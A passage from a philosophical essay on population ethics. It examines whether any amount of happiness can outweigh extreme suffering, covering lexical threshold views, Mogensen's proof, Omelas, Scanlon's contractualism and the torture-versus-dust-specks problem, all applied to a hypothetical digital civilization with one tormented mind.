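Tomasik sides with people in the moment of torture when judging whether suffering can be outweighed. A calm person might agree in advance to be tortured for a large enough reward, and might be glad of the bargain afterwards. Tomasik does not think this settles the matter, because the person was not in agony when they agreed, and people often forget how bad past pain was. He concedes that someone in extreme bliss might accept an eternity of later suffering to prolong it, and that nobody can judge between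 the blissful and the tortured from a neutral position.

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, defends a similar test with two conditions. The sufferers must find their suffering unbearable, meaning they could not consent to it even if they tried their hardest, and they must believe, even if only for a moment, that no good could outweigh it. He thinks we should minimise the number of such moments. For beings that cannot make these judgments, such as non-human animals, he counts suffering that feels about as intense. The same rule would cover a digital victim with no concept of consent.

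Vinding also challenges his opponents to say according to whom happiness outweighs such suffering. The victims deny that it does, so he thinks the best remaining option is to rely on happy beings who say that their happiness justifies what others endure. He finds that option profoundly unsympathetic. His opponents can reply that how much an experience matters depends on how it feels and how long it lasts, not on anyone's verdict, and that a person in agony is in no position to assess a trillion other lives.

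The consent test has other problems, several of which Tomasik raises himself. Someone who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no selfish reason to agree to it, so even a pinprick could fail the test. To avoid this, he suggests asking whether sufferers would consent if they were later going to experience all the world's pleasures and pains themselves. This is very close to Bergman's thought experiment, except that Tomasik asks during the pain rather than before it. Under this version, most people would accept the pinprick for the sake of paradise, but some might not, and the threshold would vary from person to person.

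Tomasik credits another variation to Elliot Olds. In it, someone being tortured can choose to go back to the moment before they agreed to the torture, with their brain exactly as it was then. The pain would stop at once, but they would make the same choice again and the torture would return. If they still prefer this to not existing, they seem to accept the bargain even while in agony. Tomasik expects he would choose not to exist, but others might choose to go back, and by this test their torture would not be beyond the threshold.

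The most serious problem is that the same test can be applied to pleasure. A pleasure might be so intense that, while it lasts, the person would accept any amount of later suffering to continue it. A "consent-based positive utilitarian" could treat that person's judgment as decisive and approve of the pleasure whatever suffering follows. Tomasik considers this position valid but counterintuitive. He rejects it because it doesn't fit his moral feelings, and he says there is no right answer. Vinding doubts that such pleasures exist but is certain that the corresponding agonies do. He may be right about humans, but designers of digital minds might be able to create both.

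The test also sets a very low threshold. Someone may live eighty wonderful years except for one minute of pain so terrible that they would have given up everything to end it. On Vinding's view, the rest of that life cannot outweigh that minute. He defends this with a case in which the person dearest to you can either go on living but go through a period of unendurable suffering, or die painlessly without causing anyone grief. He thinks the painless death is clearly better. Many people would agree if the suffering lasted for years, but I suspect very few would if it lasted a minute and decades of happiness followed. The person concerned might well disagree too.

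### The very repugnant conclusion

Defenders of a threshold also argue that the alternatives are worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that adding up welfare seems to imply that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. He called this the repugnant conclusion. The *very* repugnant conclusion is that any number of horrible lives, together with enough lives barely worth living, would be better than any number of excellent lives.

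Ten billion excellent lives at +100 each add up to one trillion. Ten billion lives of torment at −1,000 each add up to minus ten trillion. If we add more than 110 trillion lives at +0.1 each to the tormented population, its total rises above one trillion, and a total utilitarian who measures welfare in real numbers must prefer it to the population of excellent lives. The lexical threshold view avoids this conclusion because the lives of torment are beyond the threshold.

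Teo Ajantaival, who defends views on which nothing has positive value except by relieving problems, describes an even worse version of the conclusion. A life barely worth living could be dull and painless, but it could also be what he calls a "rollercoaster life", with unbearable suffering worth −1,000 and bliss worth +1,000.1. If only the total for each life matters, we can replace every dull life in the example with a rollercoaster life, so that everyone in the supposedly better population undergoes unbearable suffering.

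The same substitution is possible in a successor civilization. A trillion minds could each have a life worth +1 overall and still spend part of it in torment. Mogensen's threshold applies to the welfare of whole lives, so if the welfare of a life is a sum, none of these minds counts as a victim, though all of them do by Tomasik's and Vinding's tests. People who want a threshold therefore have to decide whether it applies to whole lives or to moments within them.

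Archimedean views have another unattractive implication, which Nebel calls the negative repugnant conclusion. For any number of horrible lives, some larger number of lives that are very nearly worth living would be worse. For example, it would be better for billions of people to be tortured from birth to death than for a large enough population to have lives that fall just short of being worth living. Views with a threshold avoid this implication too.

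But the view has a repugnant conclusion of its own. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a reply to Bergman, presents it as a mugging. Someone threatens to make one person suffer extremely unless you inflict suffering just short of the threshold on a million others. If you accept the threshold, you should agree, and keep agreeing each time the mugger demands ten more victims, without limit. The objection is that this produces far more suffering in total and no happiness in return. Bergman answers that this assumes what it needs to prove, since he thinks the one person's extreme suffering is the greater total. He is right that "more suffering in total" presupposes a common scale, but the bargain looks terrible even without assuming one.

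Ajantaival accepts that threshold views have such implications but argues that they are less repugnant than the very repugnant conclusion. The mugger's bargain at least spares someone from something worse, whereas the very repugnant conclusion allows torment for the sake of pleasures that relieve no one's suffering. This distinction is reasonable, and it favours the threshold view when the choice is between happiness for some and torment for others. It does much less to justify imposing nearly unbearable suffering on billions of people to spare one person from something worse.

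### What the view implies about the one-victim civilization

On this view, as on almost every other, the civilization is worse than it would be without the victim. It is also worse than no successor, because a whole life of extreme suffering exceeds every threshold described so far, unless the victim would somehow consent to it. Vinding applies the same reasoning to the actual world and says it would have been better if the world had never existed. He says the fault lies with the world rather than his principle.

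For a consequentialist such as Bergman, creating the civilization would be wrong if the alternative is no successor and nobody else's extreme suffering is at stake. He distinguishes accepting some suffering to prevent worse suffering from creating torture along with enough pleasure to balance it, and creating the civilization would be an example of the second. But if creating it were the only way to prevent two equally terrible lives elsewhere, his view would count in favour of creating it. Vinding rejects bringing a world like Omelas into existence because he considers creating happiness unnecessary by comparison with such suffering.

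A strict consequentialist who holds this view would have to approve of painlessly ending the civilization if nothing gentler could spare the victim and no extreme suffering would result elsewhere. Bergman resists acting on that conclusion because he is uncertain about morality, values cooperation with people who disagree, and thinks irreversible acts need unusually strong justification. Vinding holds that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence. These are reasons not to trust anyone with the decision in practice, but the view still ranks the painless end above another day of the victim's torment.

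## Deriving the threshold from principles about populations

Bergman and Vinding both start from judgments about torture itself, so their arguments are unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't share those judgments. In *The weight of suffering* (final version in the *Journal of Philosophy*, 2024), Mogensen derives the lexical threshold view from five premises that many people find plausible, none of which is about weighing happiness against torture. He asks what we would have to give up to reject the conclusion.

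### The five premises

Three of the premises are structural, meaning they concern how the relation "at least as good as" behaves and not what is good or bad. X, Y and Z stand for any populations.

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. In symbols, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Transitivity:** if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Separability:** as before, X ≽ Y if and only if X + Z ≽ Y + Z.

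The remaining premises are about good and bad lives. A life is barely bad if it is only just not worth living. Here *t* stands for one tortured life, *b* for one barely bad life, and *nb* for *n* barely bad lives.

- **The torture premise:** some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad lives. There is a number *m* such that, for every *n*, *nb* ≻ *mt*.
- **The outweighing premise:** whatever good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes things worse overall. For any X, any Y made up only of lives worth living, and any kind of bad life, there is some number *n* of those bad lives such that X ≻ X + Y + *n* bad lives.

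Mogensen calls these two CON-RRC and AO ("always outweighable"). "RRC" stands for the reverse repugnant conclusion, which is the name Mulgan (2002) uses in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* for what Nebel calls the negative repugnant conclusion. It says that enough lives almost worth living would be worse than any given number of lives of agony. Mogensen also traces it to Carlson (1998), in *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*. People who accept the torture premise usually do so because they can't believe this conclusion.

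Some made-up figures show why total utilitarians can't avoid it. If a tortured life is worth −1,000,000 and a barely bad life is worth −0.1, then ten billion tortured lives total minus ten quadrillion, and so do a hundred quadrillion barely bad lives. With any more barely bad lives, their total would be worse than that of the tortured lives.

Some utilitarians defend Parfit's original repugnant conclusion by saying that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. Mulgan replies that this makes the reverse conclusion harder to accept, because a life just short of being worth living must also be better than it sounds. Nebel supposes that most affluent Westerners' lives are barely worth living. It would then be better for billions of people to be tortured all their lives than for a large enough population to live slightly less well than affluent Westerners do.

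The outweighing premise is appealing because many people think that no lives, however valuable, could justify accepting an unlimited number of lives that are not worth living. Mogensen concedes that they may be less confident when the bad lives are only barely bad, but he expects that many will still hold this view.

### From ten billion victims to one

The torture premise is only that *some* number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones. If that number is ten billion, it seems possible to accept the premise and still think that a single tortured life is no worse than, say, a million barely bad lives.

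But if one tortured life is at least as good as a million barely bad lives, we can start with two tortured lives and exchange one of them for a million barely bad lives. By separability, the other tortured life makes no difference to the comparison, so the result is no better than what we started with. We can then exchange the other tortured life in the same way. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million barely bad lives. If we start with ten billion tortured lives and exchange them all, the same reasoning shows that they are at least as good as ten quadrillion barely bad lives. This contradicts the torture premise that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives.

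It would not help to suppose that one tortured life is as bad as a trillion barely bad lives instead of a million, because the last number would be larger but still finite. So one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. Mogensen borrows this technique from Karsten Klint Jensen and from Nebel, who applies it to excellent and mediocre lives.

### From barely bad lives to happy ones

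By the outweighing premise, adding enough barely bad lives to a universe of a trillion flourishing minds would make it worse than an empty universe. If a quintillion would be enough, replacing them all with one tortured life would make the universe even worse, because one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. The universe would then contain only the one-victim civilization, so that civilization is worse than an empty universe.

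Adding more flourishing minds doesn't change the result. It might then take a sextillion barely bad lives to make the whole population bad, but one tortured life is worse than even that many.

The table gives the full proof. Lines 1 to 5 assume, for contradiction, that one tortured life is not worse than some number of barely bad lives.

| Line | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *t* ≽ *kb*, for some number *k* | The assumption, with completeness |
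| 2 | 2*t* ≽ *kb* + *t* | Line 1 and separability, adding *t* to both sides |
| 3 | *kb* + *t* ≽ 2*kb* | Line 1 and separability, adding *kb* to both sides |
| 4 | 2*t* ≽ 2*kb* | Lines 2 and 3, with transitivity |
| 5 | *mt* ≽ *mkb* | The same steps repeated; this contradicts the torture premise |
| 6 | *nb* ≻ *t*, for every *n* | The assumption was false |
| 7 | X ≻ X + Y + *nb*, for some *n* | The outweighing premise |
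| 8 | X + Y + *nb* ≻ X + Y + *t* | Line 6 and separability, adding X + Y to both sides |
| 9 | X ≻ X + Y + *t* | Lines 7 and 8, with transitivity |

Line 9 is the lexical threshold view. The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects line 9 has to reject at least one premise.

The proof's premises are harder to accept together than separately because both concern the same kind of barely bad life. It has to be mild enough that no number of such lives is as bad as ten billion lives of torture, but bad enough that sufficiently many of them outweigh any amount of happiness. Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, gives the example of a life that lasts one second and contains only a barely noticeable pain. It is easy to believe that no number of these lives is as bad as ten billion lives of torture, but much harder to believe that enough of them would outweigh a trillion flourishing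 lives. If the barely bad life is instead eighty years of low spirits with too few pleasures to make up for them, the outweighing premise becomes more convincing and the torture premise less so. Some people will accept both premises about a single kind of life, but they should check that they aren't picturing a different life for each premise.

### Giving up a structural principle

Mogensen cannot take seriously giving up transitivity, though a few philosophers have proposed it. He thinks separability is almost as compelling. Without it, whether we should create a civilization could depend on who lives in parts of the universe we can never affect. Parfit famously objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

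Baker describes a stranger consequence of one way of rejecting separability. On this view, each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, so the total value of happiness approaches a ceiling, while every bad life counts in full. A civilization with many happy members and one unhappy one could then be better than no civilization at all. But enough identical civilizations, even if they were too far apart to affect one another, would make the universe worse than an empty one.

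Completeness is easier to give up. Nebel illustrates why with two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*. Neither seems better than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either, since adding one more great song to *Revolver* would not necessarily make it better than *Rubber Soul*. Mogensen finds it plausible that some populations are incomparable in the same way.

The proof uses completeness only in line 1. Without it, we can no longer get from ten billion tortured lives to one, but lines 7 to 9 still work if we replace *t* with *mt*. The result is a weaker threshold:

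X ≻ X + Y + *mt*.

If *m* is ten billion, a civilization with ten billion victims is worse than no civilization, however many happy members it has. Mogensen doubts that this would reassure people who dislike the original threshold. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> future people, of whom ten billion would be only one in a billion billion.

The weaker threshold also counts against the one-victim civilization. Suppose that civilization were at least as good as nothing. By separability and transitivity, ten billion separate copies of it would also be at least as good as nothing. But the copies would contain ten billion victims, and under the weaker threshold no amount of happiness can make up for that many. Baker uses this copying argument, and Mogensen reaches the same result another way in a footnote. So if we drop completeness and keep the other premises, the one-victim civilization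 is either worse than nothing or incomparable with it.

Under Ord's looser definition, someone can set the threshold at a million victims and think that one victim can be offset. That position is also inconsistent with separability and transitivity, even if we don't assume completeness.

Incomparability could still affect what we may do. If choosing an outcome is wrong only when some alternative is better, it would be permissible either to create an incomparable civilization or not to create it. The victim would then not disqualify the civilization, but nobody could justify creating it on the grounds that it is better than nothing. This position has problems too. Mogensen mentions well-known paradoxes for people with incomplete preferences, and Nebel, who recommended giving up completeness, now seriously doubts whether values can be incomparable at all.

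### Accepting the reverse repugnant conclusion

One could also reject the torture premise by accepting the reverse repugnant conclusion. A tortured life is then as bad as some finite number of barely bad lives. If that number is a million, and it would take a quadrillion barely bad lives to disqualify a civilization of a trillion flourishing lives, then one tortured life would not be nearly enough to disqualify it.

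Total utilitarians can say this without accepting anything new, since they are already committed to the reverse repugnant conclusion. It implies that ten billion digital minds in agony would be better than a sufficiently vast number whose lives fall just short of being worth living. Mogensen cites the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, who say they cannot see why the conclusion is repugnant. For everyone else, it is hard to accept. Mogensen suggests that his argument may be a reason to accept it in spite of how it sounds, and to be more lenient towards total utilitarianism.

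Someone who rejects the torture premise still faces some of the problems that threshold views face. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that views on which quantity can always make up for quality face a dilemma much like the one their rivals face, so avoiding that dilemma is not a good reason to switch.

A middle position holds that a large number of tortured lives is neither better nor worse than a vast number of barely bad ones. Given that adding a bad life always makes things worse, this position again requires giving up completeness. Mogensen shows that it achieves little. By the outweighing premise, enough barely bad lives would make any happy civilization worse than nothing. On the middle position, a large enough group of tortured lives is not at least as good as those barely bad lives, however many there are. The happy civilization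 together with the tortured lives is therefore not at least as good as nothing. If it were, it would be better than the same civilization with the barely bad lives, and separability rules that out. The copying argument extends this result to a single victim.

### Lives good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones

The last option is to reject the outweighing premise. Some lives would then be so good that adding enough of them makes the world better, no matter how many barely bad lives are added with them. Nebel's method of representing each life's welfare with two numbers gives this result.

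As Southan points out in a summary of the paper, one tortured life would still be worse than any number of barely bad lives. But excellent lives and tortured lives would both outweigh any number of barely bad lives, so the barely bad lives could no longer be used to compare the two. The proof would then leave open whether enough excellent lives can offset a tortured one. Someone who takes this way out can say that the trillion flourishing minds outweigh the victim, but needs a separate argument for it.

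The drawback is that an excellent civilization would still be better than no civilization even if it ran an unlimited number of minds that would have been better off never existing. Many people will accept this if each of those minds is unhappy for only a second, but far fewer will if each has decades of mild misery. Baker quotes Mogensen as saying that this may strike us as the most repugnant claim of all.

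Mogensen thinks the outweighing premise deserves much more attention, partly because most creatures capable of welfare are small animals with short lives. He cites estimates of about 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens. A cod may produce a million or more young, almost all of which die early, and a brief life that ends in a painful death could easily not be worth living. These lives may be only slightly bad, because they are so short and the animals may be barely conscious when they die. But if the outweighing premise is true, enough of these lives could outweigh all human happiness, even if none of the animals were tortured. If it is false, the best human lives might outweigh any number of them. A digital civilization that ran vast numbers of very simple minds would raise the same question.

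People who dislike the threshold would be mistaken to reject both the torture premise and the outweighing premise. Suppose that some number of excellent lives justifies any number of barely bad lives, and that for any number of tortured lives, some number of barely bad lives is worse. Then those same excellent lives justify any number of tortured lives. Baker calls this the repugnant elitist conclusion and treats it as absurd. It implies that a sufficiently flourishing civilization could contain a trillion victims for every happy member and still be better than nothing.

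Baker thinks that a population with one hellish life and ten trillion heavenly ones seems good overall. Because the proof is valid, anyone who is more confident of that than of the five premises taken together should conclude that at least one premise is false, even before knowing which. Mogensen's argument therefore can't persuade people who are already sure that the victim doesn't disqualify the civilization, but it does show that they must accept one of the claims above. It is most persuasive to people who had no firm view about the civilization but were confident that ten billion lives of torture are worse than any number of barely bad ones.

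### Vinding's comments

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding welcomes the working paper but thinks it frames the choice unfairly. Mogensen repeatedly refers to the "disturbing implications" of the lexical threshold view, above all that it seems to favour extinction, though Vinding denies that it must. Mogensen does not describe the implications of rejecting the view in the same way, although one could argue that they are more disturbing. The complaint seems fair, because preferring ten billion lives of agony to a large enough number of lives that are almost worth living is at least as hard to accept as preferring an empty universe to the one-victim civilization.

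Vinding also objects to the name "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", because the principle does not imply utilitarianism. It compares extremely bad lives with good ones and doesn't address other possible bads, such as killing or violations of rights. Someone could hold that no happiness makes up for a tortured life and also that murder is comparably bad. This matters for Mogensen's thought experiment, in which we can spare a suffering child only by destroying a happy city. A reader may recoil from the destruction without believing that the citizens' happiness outweighs the child's misery. Vinding would rather start from an empty world and ask whether to create the happy people and the victim together. The choice between the one-victim civilization and no successor has this same form.

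Vinding's last objection is to using the child in Omelas as the example of extreme suffering. He calls the child's misery horrific but exceedingly mild compared with how bad suffering can get, so a defender of the threshold could place it well below the child's level of welfare. Doubts about whether the child's suffering outweighs the happiness of Omelas would then have little bearing on the view. A defender can't make the same reply about the one-victim civilization, because its victim suffers at or near the worst level possible for a whole lifetime.

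## The view that the wrong lies in how the victim is treated

Some people who reject Omelas object less to how much the child suffers than to the citizens keeping a child locked up and living off its misery. They can accept that the happiness of Omelas is greater than the child's suffering and still think the bargain is wrong. Most people reason similarly about a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. They think the killing would be wrong even if five survivors are a better outcome than one.

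### Refusing to take part

Mogensen thinks this objection explains our reaction to Le Guin's story better than a threshold does. Many readers sympathise with the people who walk away. Leaving makes sense if these people think the city is wronging the child and want no part in it. It would be pointless as an attempt to bring about a better outcome, because the child stays in the cellar and Mogensen cannot see what good leaving does. So readers may sympathise with those who leave without believing that no happiness could make up for the child's suffering.

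He suggests that readers sympathise with an absolute constraint against using an innocent person, in certain ways, as a means to benefit oneself or others. Such a constraint limits what each of us may do, but does not require us to make violations as rare as possible. Someone who accepts it would refuse to torture one child even if that were the only way to stop two strangers from each torturing another child. Bergman's view implies the opposite, because he ranks outcomes by how much extreme suffering they contain. Critics find the constraint puzzling, since anyone who thinks torture is terrible might be expected to want less of it. Defenders usually answer that the child has a claim against being tortured by *us*, and that the good we could do elsewhere does not cancel that claim.

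Most citizens of Omelas never touch the child, so they do not break the constraint themselves. They are complicit because they knowingly benefit from the arrangement and help to keep it going. Firenze, in *‘[T]hey, Like the Child, Are Not Free’*, defends the citizens who stay and doubts that leaving absolves anyone. Those who leave have no plan to help the child, and if the child is ever released, the people who stayed will have done it. Even if those who left founded a New Omelas without a victim, they would only have left the child behind.

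This is a good reply to anyone who thinks leaving is enough, but it doesn't show that staying is acceptable. Someone who stops buying goods made by slaves frees nobody and may have a duty to do much more, but continuing to buy them would still have been wrong. The story also gives little support to Firenze's hope of reform from within, since most citizens come to accept the terms.

### The child in a far-off country

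Mogensen tests his explanation by changing the story. The child now lives in a far-off country, and the happiness of Omelas does not depend on its suffering. The only connection is that any effort to spare the child would destroy the city. Mogensen no longer has the same reaction. It does not seem obvious to him that the beauty and delight of Omelas are too little to justify letting the suffering go on.

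The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite reaction. He holds that the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one person. According to Mogensen, he says his reaction is the same when the suffering is not a means to anyone's benefit. However, Mayerfeld was discussing James's lost soul, who is tortured, while Le Guin's child is starved and neglected. One person could therefore have both reactions, thinking that great happiness can make up for misery like the child's but not for a lifetime of torture.

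Mogensen's variant also changes more than it needs to. It moves the child far away, which may itself weaken our sympathy, and it makes the rescuers destroy a city. Besides objecting to the destruction, Vinding says in his comments for the Center for Reducing Suffering that the case may appeal to status quo bias, our tendency to favour whatever already exists. The basic one-victim civilization is a cleaner test because nobody uses the victim and nobody has to destroy anything. Readers who don't object to creating it were probably objecting to exploitation in Omelas, while those who still object must have some other reason.

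Another of Mayerfeld's cases also involves no exploitation. Hospitals give surgery patients anaesthesia. Suppose we spent the money instead on a drug that made happy people happier, and that the extra pleasure was as intense as the pain the anaesthesia would have prevented. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* presents this case and asks whether we would choose to enhance the pleasure of a thousand serene monks over sparing a smaller group of patients. Most people would surely choose the anaesthesia, and they can't be objecting to anyone using the patients as a means. But they could make this choice without believing in a threshold, simply because they think intense pain matters a good deal more than equally intense pleasure.

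### Justifying a burden to the person who bears it

A constraint against using people does not protect a victim whom nobody uses. A broader idea is that we must be able to justify a burden to each person who bears it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this idea into a theory called contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Scanlon explains in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that the objection must be personal, meaning that it concerns what living under the principle would be like for the person who objects. It must also take into account other people's reasons for wanting the principle.

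*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without shutting off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and many people are watching a World Cup match that won't be over for an hour. His injury will not get worse if he waits.

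Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, even if millions are watching. No viewer could claim that missing fifteen minutes of football is worse than Jones's hour of electric shocks. Another million viewers would add more weak complaints without making any of them stronger. A total utilitarian has to say that Jones should wait if enough people are enjoying the match.

Bertram thought the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions, though he joked that some Harvard philosophers might free Jones immediately. One of his readers raised a more serious problem. Freeing Jones relieves a harm, while the viewers lose only a benefit, so our reaction may come from caring more about harms than benefits rather than from objecting to adding them up across people. This is a problem for Scanlon's general claim, but it makes the case more relevant to the one-victim civilization, which also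 sets one mind's agony against other minds' happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes clear that the viewers lose only a benefit by stipulating that they would feel less excitement but no distress.

Scanlon originally argued that we should compare objections one person at a time and never combine them. He now calls this a mistake. Suppose the tide is rising and a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another. If we compare people one at a time, each has an equally strong reason to want to be saved, so we have no basis for favouring the five. On Scanlon's new account, one of the five has a reason that balances the lone stranger's, and the reasons of the other four remain unbalanced. The lone stranger therefore cannot reasonably reject a principle that allows the rescuer to save the five.

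But if five people's reasons can count together, a million viewers' reasons might too. Scanlon answers that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision. The television company led its viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and may have charged them for it, so it owes them something. Jones's agony releases the company from that obligation, so there are no obligations to add up. Routine maintenance does not, so the company should do it when few people are watching. Scanlon thinks that if even a promised match doesn't count against Jones's agony, the momentary enjoyment of unrelated strangers doesn't count either.

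Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance and that judgments about it are moral judgments, which makes his theory less useful as an explanation of morality. Someone who would let the match continue can say that the viewers' enjoyment is relevant, and he has no general rule to show that it isn't.

### Adding up only comparable claims

The philosophers Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve defend a more definite rule, known as limited aggregation. We may add people's claims together only if each is comparable in strength to the strongest claim on the other side. Saving enough people from losing their legs can outweigh saving one person from death, but curing any number of headaches cannot. Kamm calls benefits too small to count in such a choice "irrelevant utilities". Scanlon credits her with the idea of relevance, though he thinks relevance also depends on how the people are related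 and what the decision is about.

The best-known difficulty arises when more than two groups need help. Suppose that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it, and that we can help only one of these groups:

| Who needs help | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 | 100 |
| Twenty people | 15 | 300 |
| Three hundred people | 2 | 600 |

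If the choice is between Alice and the twenty, we should help the twenty, because their claims are strong enough to count and add up to more than hers. If it is between the twenty and the three hundred, we should help the three hundred for the same reason. But if it is between the three hundred and Alice, we should help Alice, because a claim of 2 is too weak to count against a claim of 100. These verdicts form a cycle, so treating them as a ranking of outcomes would violate transitivity, the principle Mogensen cannot seriously consider giving up.

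Voorhoeve avoids the circle by comparing every claim with the strongest competing claim in the whole choice. When all three groups need help, Alice's claim makes those of the three hundred irrelevant, and we should help the twenty. But if someone else rescues Alice before we decide, we should help the three hundred instead. Oddly, Alice's presence determines which of the other groups we help, though we would not help her in either case.

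Van Gils, writing for contractualists, concludes that every version of this approach fails when more than two groups compete. He urges Scanlon's followers to prefer a theory that can handle any number of groups, even though his own proposal can't justify Scanlon's verdict about Jones. A civilization of a trillion minds would contain claims of every strength, so its planners would often face choices like the one about Alice. The problem doesn't arise if the only choice is between relieving one mind's torment and giving a trillion others some trivial pleasure.

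### Exploitation, by-products and accidents

Whether a successor civilization wrongs its victims depends, on these views, on why they suffer and what it would cost to help them.

Suppose first that the civilization torments some minds because their suffering is useful, for example to teach other minds to recognise distress. This is the closest case to Omelas, and Mogensen's constraint forbids it however useful the training is. Contractualists will usually agree, because the victims could reasonably reject a principle that let others torment them for modest benefits. They may disagree if the training is the only way to save many other minds from similar torment. The claims on both sides would then be comparable, and anyone who accepts limited aggregation without a separate constraint might allow the training, though an absolute constraint would still forbid it.

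Suffering could also be an unintended by-product of some process that the civilization relies on. The process might create tormented minds that contribute nothing, and the designers would remove them if they knew how. Nobody is using these victims as a means, so the constraint against using people doesn't apply, even if the designers foresee the suffering. But the victims' objection to the process is just as strong as if the designers had intended the pain. If the process only makes a trillion happy minds slightly happier, the designers should shut it down, just as the station should interrupt the match. If the happy minds would die without it, their claims are comparable to the victims', and how many of them there are matters.

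It also matters whether the victims shared in the benefits. Scanlon asks what it is like to live under a principle in general, and the same individual may stand to gain and to lose from it. A mind that enjoyed centuries of happiness while running a tiny risk of torment has gained something from the process that later harms it. A mind that the process creates, and that never feels anything but pain, has gained nothing. (Contractualists disagree about how much a low risk weakens the objection of someone who turns out to be unlucky.)

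Finally, a mind might fall into torment through a malfunction that nobody caused or could have foreseen. The only question then is whether the others must help, which depends on what each of them would lose. If a rescue would interrupt a trillion minds' entertainment for fifteen minutes, the case is like the transmitter room, and refusing to help is wrong. If it would kill them all, the case resembles Mogensen's far-off country, and most defenders of these views would allow them not to rescue the victim. The hardest case is a rescue that would leave everyone alive but reduce flourishing lives to dull ones. Defenders of limited aggregation would have to decide whether having a dull life instead of a flourishing one is comparable to a lifetime of torment, which their rule doesn't settle.

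On this view, if nobody can help the victim, no matter what they sacrifice, then nobody is treating the victim wrongly. People who accept a threshold will think this misses what matters most, because the victim suffers just as much as if someone had planned the suffering.

Scanlon's contractualism also covers only rational beings, since only they can have reasons to accept or reject principles. A digital mind might be able to suffer but be too simple to reason. Scanlon says that the suffering of such beings gives us reasons, and that ignoring these reasons is morally objectionable, but he has no theory of this part of morality. Designers could even make their victims simple on purpose, and we could not use contractualism to judge how strong the victims' claims were.

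### Why the civilization need not be worse than nothing

These views condemn tormenting a mind, running a harmful process and refusing to help. Condemning such acts and policies doesn't commit anyone to the claim that an empty universe would be better. Someone can think that slavery in ancient Athens was a terrible wrong without wishing that nobody had ever lived there.

Contractualists have a further reason not to make that claim. As Munoz-Dardé (2019) explains in *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity*, Scanlon's account of what we owe to each other counts only concerns that bear directly on individuals, which excludes direct appeals to impersonal values such as natural beauty or cultural goods. An empty universe contains nobody whose life could go better or worse, so comparing it with a civilization looks like a question about impersonal value, which contractualism leaves open.

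There is still a simple argument that the creators of the one-victim civilization act wrongly. If they create nothing, the trillion flourishing minds never exist and so cannot complain, but if they create the civilization, the victim has an overwhelming complaint. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that many people believe it is wrong to have a child whose life will be miserable, while fewer think it is wrong not to have a happy one. On this reasoning, knowingly creating the victim is wrong even though nobody uses the victim, and the happiness of the other minds does not justify it.

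The argument may prove too much, because it seems to apply equally to a victim whose life is only slightly worse than no life at all. Contractualists can reply that existing people may have strong reasons to want successors. Those reasons might justify creating someone whose life is slightly bad, but it is much harder to believe they could justify creating someone whose whole life is torment.

Once the civilization exists, each flourishing mind also has a claim not to be killed, so anyone who reasons this way has a strong objection to ending the civilization.

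## The view that enough good can outweigh any suffering

Total utilitarians would leave Jones in the transmitter room if enough people were watching the football. Most people find this hard to accept. Defenders of Archimedean views argue that anyone who rejects such conclusions has to give up something even more obvious, but they rarely try to make the conclusions themselves attractive.

### Torture or dust specks

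Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, posed the best-known problem of this kind in *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a blog post of 30 October 2007. He asked readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and, for each of 3^^^3 people, a dust speck that irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, barely long enough to notice. Neither outcome affects the person choosing, and Yudkowsky excluded knock-on effects such as car crashes.

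The number uses a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth invented. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of exponents, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 3^3, or 3<sup>27</sup>, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

| Threes in the tower | Value |
|---|---|
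| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 4 | A number with about 3.6 trillion digits |

The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits, while 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion levels.

Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the answer was obvious but did not say what it was. Many readers who replied chose the specks. The economist Robin Hanson called torture the obvious answer, and Yudkowsky then said he agreed.

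One reader's reply, *How bad is the torture option?*, makes the case with arithmetic. It assumes that people have ten perceptions a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, or 16 billion perceptions (the reply mistakenly gives one and a half billion), so the torture is about as bad as eight quadrillion specks, which is far fewer than 3^^^3. The figures are guesses, but the reply argues that some finite figure must be right because a finite brain cannot feel infinitely bad. That doesn't follow, because a finite brain limits how intense pain can be but doesn't determine how many specks, if any, are as bad as the most intense pain.

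### Two thousand small steps

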